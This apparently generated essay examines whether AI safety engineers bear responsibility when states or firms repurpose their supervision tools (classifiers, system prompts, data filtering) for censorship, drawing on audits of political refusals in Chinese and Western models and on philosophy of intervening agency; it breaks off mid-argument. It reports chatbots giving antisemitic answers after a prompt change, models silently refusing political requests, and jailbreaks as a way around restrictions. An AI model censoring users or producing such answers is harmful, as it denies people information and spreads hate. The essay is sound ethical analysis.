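# The responsibility of safety engineers when others repurpose their supervision tools

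## Supervision rails, repurposing and the senses of responsibility

AI safety engineers build mechanisms that watch, steer or stop AI systems and the people who use them. An operator may want its chatbot to refuse instructions for making a bomb, or may want an alert when a user types a threat. The same mechanisms can serve censorship, surveillance or propaganda, often when used by people the engineer has never met. Whether the engineer bears any responsibility for the result is a question in the ethics of technology that draws on older arguments about weapons research and accomplices. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects cases in which states and companies have already repurposed safety methods for censorship.

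### How the rails work

A supervision rail, or "rail", is any mechanism that monitors, filters, steers or stops what an AI system or its users do. The short form comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which uses it for the controls in its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails. The first example in the toolkit's description is "not talking about politics", a sensible precaution for a bank's customer-service bot. NVIDIA's rails act during a conversation, but developers can also intervene much earlier, while training the model.

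The earliest place to intervene is the training data. A language model learns from hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer who removes the documents on a subject gets a model that knows little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. In the full procedure, a keyword list flags documents with two or more suspicious terms, a small classifier scores them, and those that score above a threshold are removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, although they could still use it when someone supplied it in the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues consider the method applicable to domains other than biology.

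Developers next use preferences to shape the model's conduct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model towards answers that score well. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces much of the rating with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and the results supply the preferences for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour. One known effect is that models flatter their users. With either method, the model takes on the preferences of whoever picks the raters or writes the principles.

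A system prompt is the instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It sets the model's role, priorities and limits. The operator can rewrite it in a minute at almost no cost, without changing the model itself.

Finally, classifiers are separate models that check messages to and from the main model. A classifier may read the user's message before the main model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and compare the text with a safety policy. The operator can then block the message, log it or flag the account. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output checks are the most common rails, and topic control is one of their usual purposes. In many classifiers, the policy is fixed once training ends. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, trains its classifier on artificial examples generated from its own document on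 permitted and restricted content, so new rules would ordinarily require new examples and more training.

A policy-reading classifier can apply a new policy without retraining, because it receives the written policy along with the text it judges. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the release of one such model in October 2025. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how it works. The policy goes in as the system prompt and the text as a user message. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the software finds no readable verdict, it treats the text as having failed the check. This default is cautious for a safety filter but would be harsh if a censor used the software.

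The kinds of rail differ greatly in the resources and access needed to repurpose them. Filtering a training set differently means retraining the model from scratch, which Ball and Hackemann consider feasible only for well-resourced actors with access to the whole training process. Preference training requires access to the model itself and a moderate amount of computing. System prompts and classifiers require very little, and they don't change the underlying model. Anyone with a copy of a classifier that reads a written policy can repurpose it by writing a paragraph of new policy.

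### The classifier case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer builds a policy-reading classifier to catch threats. Her first policy defines a threat of violence, gives a dozen examples, and makes exceptions for song lyrics and for news reports that quote a threat. Chatbot operators use the classifier to screen what their users type. A ministry then replaces her policy with a list of forbidden political opinions, including doubt about the last election and sympathy for a banned party. The ministry runs the classifier on posts from the country's social networks, removes the posts it flags, and gives the names of frequent offenders to the police. The engineer intended none of this and would have refused if asked.

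In this debate, the engineer is called the enabling agent, the person whose earlier act gives another the means or opportunity to do wrong. The ministry is the intervening agent, which freely uses those means to do it. The ministry supplies the list, the posts and the police, and the engineer supplied the ability to read the posts at scale. Without that, the ministry would have to rely on keyword searches, which miss paraphrases and sarcasm, or on a great many human readers.

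How she parted with the tool may matter a good deal, so the case comes in three variants.

- **Published.** She puts the classifier online for anyone to use. The ministry downloads a copy, she never hears from it, and she cannot take the copy back.
- **Built to order.** The ministry commissions the classifier from her under a contract that speaks of threats to public safety. She fits it to the country's language and slang and to the ministry's own servers. The list goes in after delivery.
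- **Sold with updates.** The ministry buys the classifier with a subscription, and every few months she sends a better version. An improvement in the reading of irony helps with the list just as much as it helps with threats. She can also stop sending them.

In all three variants, she has not agreed to the list. If the ministry's order had named the forbidden opinions and she had built the classifier to find them, censorship would have been the tool's original purpose, and nobody would have repurposed it.

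### A new policy, a new target, a new owner

Repurposing happens when someone the builder does not control uses a rail for a purpose the builder did not intend and would reject. The ministry changes both the policy and what the classifier is applied to, though it could change either one without the other.

Only the policy would change if a chatbot operator, under pressure from the ministry, replaced the rules on threats with the list of opinions but still screened only what passes between the chatbot and its users. The same tool, in the same place in the system, would flag a different set of words.

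With a new target, the ministry keeps the policy on threats but applies the classifier to citizens' private messages. Nothing technical prevents this, because a text classifier works the same way whether a machine or a person wrote the text. The builder may have advertised the wider use. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, for example, lists both filtering a model's inputs and outputs and labelling online content. An engineer who publishes such a description can hardly claim to be surprised when somebody applies her classifier to human speech, though she can still object to the list.

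A new owner can repurpose a rail without changing anything in it. Suppose a security firm buys the engineer's company and keeps the policy and the target, but starts storing every flag and sells the record to the ministry as a register of malcontents. Neither testing the classifier from outside nor inspecting the tool would reveal this, because only the use of the output has changed.

### What "responsible" can mean

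The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for his ship because of his post, he holds the storms responsible for its loss, and a court holds him responsible for the deaths. The chapter *Hart on Responsibility* counts four senses in Hart's scheme. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six and uses them to identify the sources of disputes about responsibility. The engineer's case depends on causal responsibility, blame, liability and forward-looking responsibility.

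Suppose the ministry's classifier flags a blogger's fourth post, and he spends a night in a cell. Suppose also that, in the published variant, the engineer took due care, meaning the precautions reasonably expected of someone in her position, given what she could foresee.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) borrows a test for it from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The classifier, the list, the supply of posts and an officer who acts on the flags together suffice for the blogger's night in the cell. Without the classifier, the other conditions would not suffice, so the engineer's work is a cause. The power station that supplies the ministry's servers is also a cause, so causal responsibility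 alone settles little.

Blame is the sense of responsibility in which resentment or criticism is fitting because the person acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider possible consequences, and the freedom to choose. For blame, Porter and colleagues add that the person must have failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care and respect for others. As the example is set up, the engineer did neither, so the blogger has no good reason to resent her.

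A person is liable for a harm when others can properly demand that she prevent it, repair it or pay for it. Moral liability can arguably exist without blame. If a dog slips a sound leash and ruins a neighbour's flowerbed, its owner may owe the neighbour new plants even though she did nothing wrong. Even if the engineer is not to blame, it is debatable whether she owes the blogger anything on the same grounds, such as expert evidence for his appeal.

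Legal liability depends on the legal system, and Porter and colleagues set out the rules of the common law, which is used in England and the United States, among other countries. To win a claim in negligence, the blogger would have to show that the engineer owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. She took due care, so his claim would fail on breach even if a court found that she owed him a duty. Criminal liability for assisting someone else's offence requires an intention to encourage or assist, and she had none. Contract law would not help him even in the built-to-order variant, because contractual duties are, with few exceptions, owed only to the other party. That party is the ministry, which could sue the engineer if her classifier missed too many posts.

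Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something from now on, and it requires no past fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computing ethicist Donald Gotterbarn asks computing professionals to minimise foreseeable harm whether or not anyone will later hold them to account. When the engineer reads about the blogger in a newspaper, she may be one of the few people who know what the classifier gets wrong and how to fool it. That gives her a new reason to act. If she sells updates, she also has a deadline, which is the next release date.

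Any single yes or no answer to "is the engineer responsible?" would be wrong in at least one of these senses. The engineer could also deserve blame without having caused any arrests. Suppose the ministry hinted at its plans when it ordered the classifier, the engineer chose to ignore the hints, and the system broke down before it flagged a single post. She would still deserve blame for taking the job.

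We must be equally careful about what someone is responsible for. Porter and colleagues distinguish the outputs of an AI system from the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions, and all of these from their consequences. A less careful engineer might have to answer for her own omission in publishing the classifier without mentioning misuse, but holding her answerable for the arrest would require a further argument.

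### None, full or a share

Some hold that the engineer bears no responsibility for what the ministry does. They rely on two claims that need separate defence, that a tool is neutral until somebody uses it and that the ministry's free choice breaks the link between her work and the blogger's imprisonment. Gotterbarn rejects the neutrality of computing as a misconception. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a programmer who wrote the code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole and never considered that a patient might be underneath. The device crushed a patient. The case is a strong argument against engineers considering only the technical problem in front of them. But the technician was using the device for its proper purpose and nobody chose the death, so the example doesn't address the claim about free choice.

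Others would hold her fully responsible because she made the censorship possible. She could be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Two people who push a car over a cliff together can each be fully responsible for the wreck, and the ministry is no less guilty if the engineer is guilty too. The reason given is weak, though, because making something possible is only causal responsibility, which Porter and colleagues treat as necessary for liability and for moral responsibility but never as sufficient. If it were sufficient, the firm that sold the ministry its servers would be fully responsible too. A defender of this answer has to show how the engineer differs from the server firm, most plausibly in what she knew or how closely she fitted the tool to its use.

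The remaining answer is that the engineer's share of responsibility varies with the facts. Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, argues that developers and companies who sell a technology into a particular context are responsible for its ethical implications there, because they know the design decisions and were able to shape them. Her argument applies well to the built-to-order variant, where the engineer knew the customer and its servers. It applies much less to the published variant, where the engineer chose no context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty when it asks whether makers of mobile phones should have anticipated their use in roadside bombs. Porter and colleagues, writing about operators who take the blame for the failure of a whole system, also expect that the answers will often be "matters of degree".

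A graded answer is easy to agree with but hard to apply, because its defenders have to say what raises or lowers an engineer's share of responsibility, and the obvious factors can conflict. An engineer who publishes her classifier can foresee almost nothing about any particular user and gives up all control over the copies, while one who sells updates knows who her customer is and can stop selling them.

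## Whether safety tools are dual-use

Supervision tools are dual-use if they can serve both good and seriously harmful ends. If they are, the engineer who builds them is more like a virologist than a developer of spelling checkers, and should expect questions about misuse as virologists do.

### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

Until about 2001, people used "dual use" for technology with both civilian and military applications, commonly in export control agreements. The newer sense contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones. It arose after researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus with 100 per cent lethality, as an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania recounts in a letter in *Limits of Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2018).

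The two senses overlap only in part. A virus that lethal would make a poor military weapon because nobody could control it after release, though that might not deter a doomsday cult. A drug for post-traumatic stress is beneficial even when an army gives it to soldiers in a war zone. The newer sense, which separates beneficial uses from harmful ones, is the useful one for rails, because a ministry that jails people for their opinions is a civilian user, while an army that screens messages for threats against its barracks may be doing nothing wrong.

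If the definition of dual-use doesn't require serious harm, it covers almost everything, including a burglar's ladder and the spreadsheet where a secret police force lists dissidents. A definition that broad doesn't help an engineer decide when to be careful. A sensible threshold would depend on both how grave the harm is and how much the technology adds to what a wrongdoer could do anyway. The spreadsheet adds little, since the police could keep the same list on paper. A list of swear words for a children's game falls below the threshold. The engineer's classifier meets it because it can search millions of posts for a forbidden opinion, even when paraphrased, and the people who wrote those posts may go to prison.

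### The argument that alignment methods are dual-use

Ball and Hackemann make the most direct case for calling rails dual-use. Their paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an announcement by their university in Munich. They write about "alignment methods", under which they include data filtering, preference training, system prompts and classifiers. Their argument has five steps:

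1. Alignment methods make a model behave in line with somebody's intentions and values.
2. Nothing in the methods determines whose values these are, or guarantees that they are good.
3. Whoever chooses the values therefore decides whether the system protects people or oppresses them.
4. Some of those in a position to choose, chiefly governments and the companies that train large models, have the means and the motive to choose censorship or manipulation.
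5. Some of them have already done so.

Ball and Hackemann conclude that alignment methods are dual-use and that researchers who perfect them also perfect tools for censorship. They want researchers to take deliberate misuse into account but to continue the work, because unaligned models also do serious harm.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. A model that learns from raters' preferences learns them equally well whether the raters mark down bomb recipes or doubts about an election. The conclusion about progress needs a qualification, because an engineer can improve her classifier in ways that help the ministry a great deal or hardly at all. Better reading of irony helps enforce any policy, but a larger collection of example threats doesn't help enforce a list of forbidden opinions.

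Closing jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's restrictions, is a general-purpose improvement. Ball and Hackemann report the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the virtual private networks people use to get round internet censorship. A technique that makes jailbreaks impossible stops a would-be bomber, but a censor could also use it to stop a student from reading about a massacre.

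All alignment suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information. They also count it as misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. They concede that some cases remain disputed, such as where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins.

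The ministry's list clearly fails the human rights part of the test. The part about private interests is less precise. A shoe shop's chatbot that recommends only the shop's own shoes serves a private interest, but its customers know whose chatbot it is and can go elsewhere. A dominant chatbot that secretly favoured its owner's products would qualify as misuse, although few people would call that censorship. The test also applies to uses rather than tools, so the engineer can use it to conclude that the ministry has misused her classifier, but not to estimate beforehand how likely that was.

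### Three layers of control

Ball and Hackemann compare the methods by when they act on a model: before training, after the main training, or while the model is running ("inference time").

| | Filtering before training | Alignment after training | Control at inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
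| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Methods that require fewer resources have less lasting effects. Filtering the training data leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas further training can undo a refusal added after the main training. A system prompt or a classifier works only while the censor keeps it running.

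This ranking understates the danger in the classifier case. Ball and Hackemann measure how deeply a method changes a chatbot, where a filter only hides information the model still contains. The ministry applies its classifier to what people write. When the ministry deletes a post and sends police to the author's home, the effect is not superficial, even though the method still belongs in the cheapest column.

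### China's question banks and Grok's instructions

In 2023, China's government issued rules that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and that prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Ball and Hackemann find evidence of censorship at all three layers.

Before training, Chinese companies reportedly filter out problematic material and compile keywords for it. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved training text. The internet regulator reportedly requires each provider to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. At inference time, the Chinese model Yi-large produced an answer critical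 of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal, as Financial Times journalists observed. Ball and Hackemann take all this from press reports and other researchers' accounts, so the accuracy of the numbers depends on those sources.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's own report on a 2025 enforcement campaign. It says that companies including 360 and DeepInsight Technology had improved their language-recognition models to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. Many parents would welcome a filter against pornography, but the regulator treats it and the political filter as a single engineering task.

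Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private actor is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Relying on press reports, they write that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and that the model's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler, so an instruction that takes almost no effort to write can have effects its author cannot predict.

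Grok shows how easily an owner can give a model new values, but it is a poor example of repurposing because the company changed its own instructions in its own product, and no outside builder lost control of a tool. It is also debatable whether the changes count as misuse under Ball and Hackemann's test, since Musk announced his intention publicly and users could at least know what he intended.

### Audits of political refusals

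Pan and Xu audited nine models, four from China and five from elsewhere, by asking them 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

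Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than government pressure. If Chinese training text lacked the facts, a model should do much worse in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese companies simply built more hesitant models, the gap between the two groups should be similar on less sensitive questions, but it narrowed considerably on 30 such questions. Pan and Xu consider it plausible that companies restrict their models to satisfy the government, but they do not claim to have proved it, because they only observed the models and could not vary the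 regulation.

Models from elsewhere also suppress political speech. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from American and Chinese companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such restrictions applied. Sometimes a model cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

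The Board could not determine the cause. A model may have learned caution from the writing of people under repressive governments, its developers may have made it cautious to avoid endangering users, or someone may have restricted it deliberately. An audit can therefore find political suppression even when no one has censored the model.

### Telling a safety refusal from a political one

A model's refusal to help overthrow a government could reflect safety training or political censorship. To tell the two apart, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts for *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* and then removed the provocative part of each. For instance, a request for ways to undermine the "One China" principle becomes a question about diplomatic strategies for Taiwan's recognition. They count a refusal of the milder version as censorship.

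By this measure, most refusals were due more to the prompts' wording than to their politics. GPT-4o refused 37 per cent of the original prompts but only 7 per cent of the mild ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 32 per cent to under 1. The rate fell less, from 26 per cent to 12, for a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its R1 model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B seems to have the highest censorship rate, at 27 per cent, but that figure is based on few replies, because 87 per cent of its replies to the mild prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical.

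The method's weakness is its definition of censorship. An overly timid model that avoids any mention of Taiwan would count as a censor even if nobody had a political motive for making it timid.

A better test is to keep the request the same and change only the place. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the city was Chinese, which caution alone would not explain.

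Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request would organise people or only express an opinion, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organising affected refusals more than opposition did. The models were more likely to refuse help with organising even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This is hard to explain as a precaution against violence, but it fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

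Liu and colleagues had less success when they compared Chinese and American models directly. They matched 58 harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

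This result does not necessarily contradict the large differences Pan and Xu found, because the prompts were not comparable. Pan and Xu asked for facts about Chinese politics. The political requests here came from a collection about rigging elections, staging coups and persecuting minorities, which safety engineers everywhere want models to refuse. An auditor can't tell a censor from a careful developer by counting refusals alone, so accusing someone of censorship requires a design like the one with the changed cities.

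Even that design shows where a political boundary lies but not who drew it. The bias may come from training data, later training or an explicit policy. Models can pick up a government's preferences without a rail. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’...*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Ball and Hackemann attribute similar findings to the Chinese text available for training, which the government has heavily influenced.

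### From a shared method to a particular tool

None of this evidence links an act of censorship to a particular researcher's published tool. Chinese companies use keyword lists, refusal sets and output filters, and so do safety teams elsewhere. But keyword lists are older than language models, and a company can train its model to refuse 10,000 prompts with code it wrote itself. The regulator's report names two companies that improved their filters, but it names no outside source for those filters. The title of Ball and Hackemann's paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, claims more than the evidence supports. Some censors may have taken their methods from the alignment community's published work, but nobody has shown which censors did.

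The lack of documented cases only slightly weakens the claim that safety tools are dual-use. The mousepox research caused alarm because of what someone could do with it, and calling it dual-use didn't require an attack. A claim that an individual engineer is causally responsible also requires evidence that her tool was used. In the classifier case, we stipulate that the ministry runs the engineer's model, but in a real case an investigator would need something like a purchase order, a configuration file that names the model, or an unusual mistake that only her classifier makes. Censors rarely release such records, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none.

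### Censors have other means

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that a government can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning a model, as China has done with Western ones. They do not answer it directly, but the audits suggest that rails let a government censor more quietly and selectively than a ban does. A ban is conspicuous and deprives the country of the technology, whereas a filtered chatbot still writes business letters and answers questions about chemistry. Pan and Xu note that users may not realise a model is withholding anything, since it still gives a reply. Outsiders also have difficulty noticing. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal.

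The objection is relevant to how much difference a tool makes. If the blogger in the classifier case had named the banned party plainly, the ministry could have found him with a keyword search, and the classifier would have changed little for him. If he wrote ironically, the ministry may not have found him without it. An account of the engineer's contribution would consider the people whom only her classifier could find, and their number depends on how good it is.

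Another objection is that constitutions and courts prevent such abuse, at least in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann reply that this protection requires a strong rule of law and a state able to check what models do. They add that the US constitution would probably stop the government from censoring models but might protect a private company that slants its own. A court in the engineer's country also has little power over a foreign ministry that has already downloaded a copy of the tool.

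### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Better alignment can help or hinder misuse, depending on who wants to misuse the system. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "bad principal problem", where the principal is the actor whose wishes an AI system follows. Better alignment with a company makes its chatbot more likely to refuse a stranger who asks for bomb instructions. But if the principal is a totalitarian government, better alignment makes the system more useful for surveillance.

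In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) extend the problem to artificial general intelligence, by which they mean future AI superior to people in virtually every cognitive capacity. Alignment research tries to prevent such a system from doing terrible harm by pursuing goals its makers never intended. But a would-be dictator also needs a system that reliably carries out his plans over many steps, so an unaligned one would be almost useless to him. The same research can therefore lower the risk that AI acts against its makers' wishes and raise the risk that some people use it to dominate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that Constitutional AI's developers acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

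Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think that alignment is dual-use by definition. If a system were aligned with the interests of everyone who has moral claims, nobody could turn it against others without making it less aligned. In practice, people with enough access can replace a system's goals with their own. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it requires more access, and publishing the weights gives everyone full access to the model.

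The risk also varies with the degree of alignment and with how long it lasts. A system may follow instructions well enough to help a criminal but not be reliable enough to refuse him. Alignment is "static" if the system's goals match someone's current goals, and "dynamic" if they still match when that person's goals change. Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more sophisticated misuse.

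The distinction between static and dynamic alignment applies quite well to classifiers, even though they have no goals. A classifier with a fixed policy resembles static alignment, and the engineer's classifier, which reads whatever policy it is given, resembles dynamic alignment. Being able to change the policy is convenient for a chatbot operator with new safety rules, and the ministry needs the same feature.

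Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and it concerns catastrophes caused by systems that do not exist yet. They suggest only that a milder form of the same trade-off might exist today. They also see less danger of misuse in research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when users give it unusual or hostile inputs, because such research doesn't directly change the system's aims. This is reassuring if the threat is a user who corrupts a well-behaved system, but much less so in Ball and Hackemann's cases, where the censor controls the system and robustness protects the censorship.

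### Whether tools are morally neutral

An engineer could accept all of this and still maintain that a tool is neutral and that only its use can be wrong. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality of tools in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). He argues that values belong to people, and that someone who takes an artefact apart will find materials and a structure but no values. Its designers had values, but so many people with different aims contribute to a technology that, in his view, it makes little sense to say it contains any particular value.

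The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), using the example of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. In the account Winner used, which later scholars have disputed, the planner Robert Moses made the bridges too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people, who often depended on buses, away from a public beach. Such a bridge would go on excluding people after everyone had forgotten why it was built that way. Pitt replies that the prejudice was in Moses, not the bridges. Winner also argued that some technologies require or favour a particular distribution of power. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command whoever owns it.

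The policy-reading classifier fits Pitt's view better than the bridges do, because replacing the ministry's list with the original policy on threats removes every trace of the ministry's purpose. But under any policy, a single party writes the rules and the software applies them to any number of other people, who may never see them. A volunteer who moderates a knitting forum can use the classifier innocently. Still, its advantage over human readers grows with the number of people being watched, so it offers the most to whoever watches the most people. This supports the weaker version of Winner's claim, that a technology can favour a distribution of power without requiring it.

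Ball and Hackemann cite Winner, but their premise that alignment methods serve any purpose equally is closer to Pitt's position. An engineer therefore cannot rebut the charge that her work is dual-use by arguing that tools are neutral. A perfectly neutral tool would be clearly dual-use, since its use would depend entirely on who held it. If Winner is right about rails, "dual-use" may even be too mild a term, because rails would favour the powerful from the start.

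Pitt's argument that the classifier is neutral clears it of blame, but doesn't settle whether the engineer did wrong. Even if values are found only in people, others can judge her reasons for publishing the classifier, fitting it to the ministry's servers and sending an update.

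## Whether the repurposer's free choice relieves the engineer

The ministry could have kept the engineer's policy on threats, and many people would say that its decision to replace the policy relieves her of responsibility. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, discuss the suicide attack that killed 39 people in the Moscow metro that year. They consider it absurd to hold the bomb responsible, and instead hold responsible one of the bombers and perhaps the people who helped her. They suppose that only a few people would include Alfred Nobel, whose invention is used in many bombs.

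Nobel's position resembles the engineer's in the published variant, and there are two possible reasons for not holding him responsible. The first is that other people's free choices came between his work and the deaths. The second is that he could not have foreseen this attack, or had good enough reasons for his work despite the risk. Only the first reason would also clear an engineer who knew exactly what the ministry was planning.

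### The voluntary intervention principle

Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré gave the idea its best-known legal form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) quotes the passage, which says that a second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention is "normally held to relieve the first actor of criminal responsibility". This applies only if the second person is not acting in concert with the first and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it. Courts in England and the United States accept versions of this "voluntary intervention principle" in criminal law and in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs.

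The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists more detailed conditions. The later act must contribute significantly to the harm, and the person who performs it must act intentionally or, in some cases, recklessly, not just carelessly. That person must also be responsible for their actions, which excludes young children and the very drunk, and must not be acting under threats, natural necessity or a legal duty. The first person must not have supplied the motive for the later act.

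In the published variant, the ministry meets all these conditions. It wrote the list for its own reasons, nobody threatened it, and the engineer has never had contact with it. The condition about legal duty affects whose choice matters. A constable who detains the blogger on a valid order may only be doing what the law requires, in which case his act would not relieve the engineer. But the minister who approved the list was free to refuse, so according to the principle his choice relieves her.

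Hart and Honoré describe how courts normally reason, but the courts could be wrong. According to Bazargan-Forward, Hart and Honoré's justification depends on "agent causation", the view that a free action originates with the person who performs it and not in earlier events. If nothing outside the ministry caused its decision, then the engineer did not cause it, and the ministry alone caused the blogger's imprisonment.

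The legal philosopher Michael Moore criticised this defence in *The Metaphysics of Causal Intervention* (2000), and Bazargan-Forward considers the matter settled against Hart and Honoré. He also points out that few believers in free will need to accept their view. Almost everyone who thinks free choices are not determined in advance still accepts that one person can influence what another considers when deciding. The engineer influenced the ministry in this way, because her classifier made it easy to search millions of posts for an opinion. The ministry was still free to refuse, but she contributed to its choice.

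### Kadish's doubts

The criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish argued that, in criminal law, nobody can be said to cause another person's voluntary action. His later paper *Reckless Complicity* (1997) is more critical of the result. Someone who consciously takes an unjustified risk and kills a person can be guilty of manslaughter. But someone who takes an equally large risk that another person will kill generally escapes liability for the death, unless she meant to help. Kadish asks why another person's involvement should make such a difference.

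One possible reason is that ordinary life would become insecure if people had to worry about the crimes others might commit. The legal scholar Glanville Williams gave the example of a taxi driver who suspects that his passenger is on a criminal errand. Kadish agrees that suspicion alone should not make the driver a criminal. But suppose the driver is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so great that ignoring it would be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person behaves. The law already punishes people who directly cause harm by ignoring such a risk, and Kadish doubts that punishing the driver would make ordinary life much less secure.

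Another possible reason is that human choices are too hard to predict. Kadish accepts that natural events are on the whole easier to predict, but he writes that "people aren't all that unpredictable" and thinks a jury can sometimes be sure that a defendant knew how likely a crime was.

He concludes that the real force behind the law is an ethic of individualism, which holds that one person is not responsible for what another does. He calls this ethic deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic". Bazargan-Forward quotes a remark that the origin of the underlying view of blame is "a bit mysterious". An intuition can be right even if nobody knows its origin, but an engineer who relies on this one has little to say to someone who doesn't share it, such as the blogger.

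One of Kadish's examples is close to the published variant, in which an engineer leaves a classifier for anyone to take. A police officer leaves his gun unattended in a playground in a high-crime area. He doesn't know who will pick it up and doesn't want anyone to commit a crime with it. Kadish thinks criminal liability could be defensible in such a case, although he opposes a new general offence because America already overuses its criminal law. Even New York's unusually broad law on facilitating crime would not cover the officer, because it requires the helper to believe that a particular person probably intends a crime.

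The comparison with the officer helps the engineer in one respect. There is no good reason to leave a gun in a playground, whereas most people who download a threat classifier presumably want to catch threats. But this is an argument about whether the risk was reasonable. It can't rely on the ministry's free choice, because whoever picks up the gun also chooses freely.

### Stringer, Omar and Mouzone

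Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that a person can even be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of Omar, a notorious robber who believes the death was an accident. He also knows Omar's character, and he tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80 per cent chance of a fatal revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

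Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer fires the gun himself, again with an 80 per cent chance of killing Mouzone. His argument that Stringer is equally to blame in both cases has four steps:

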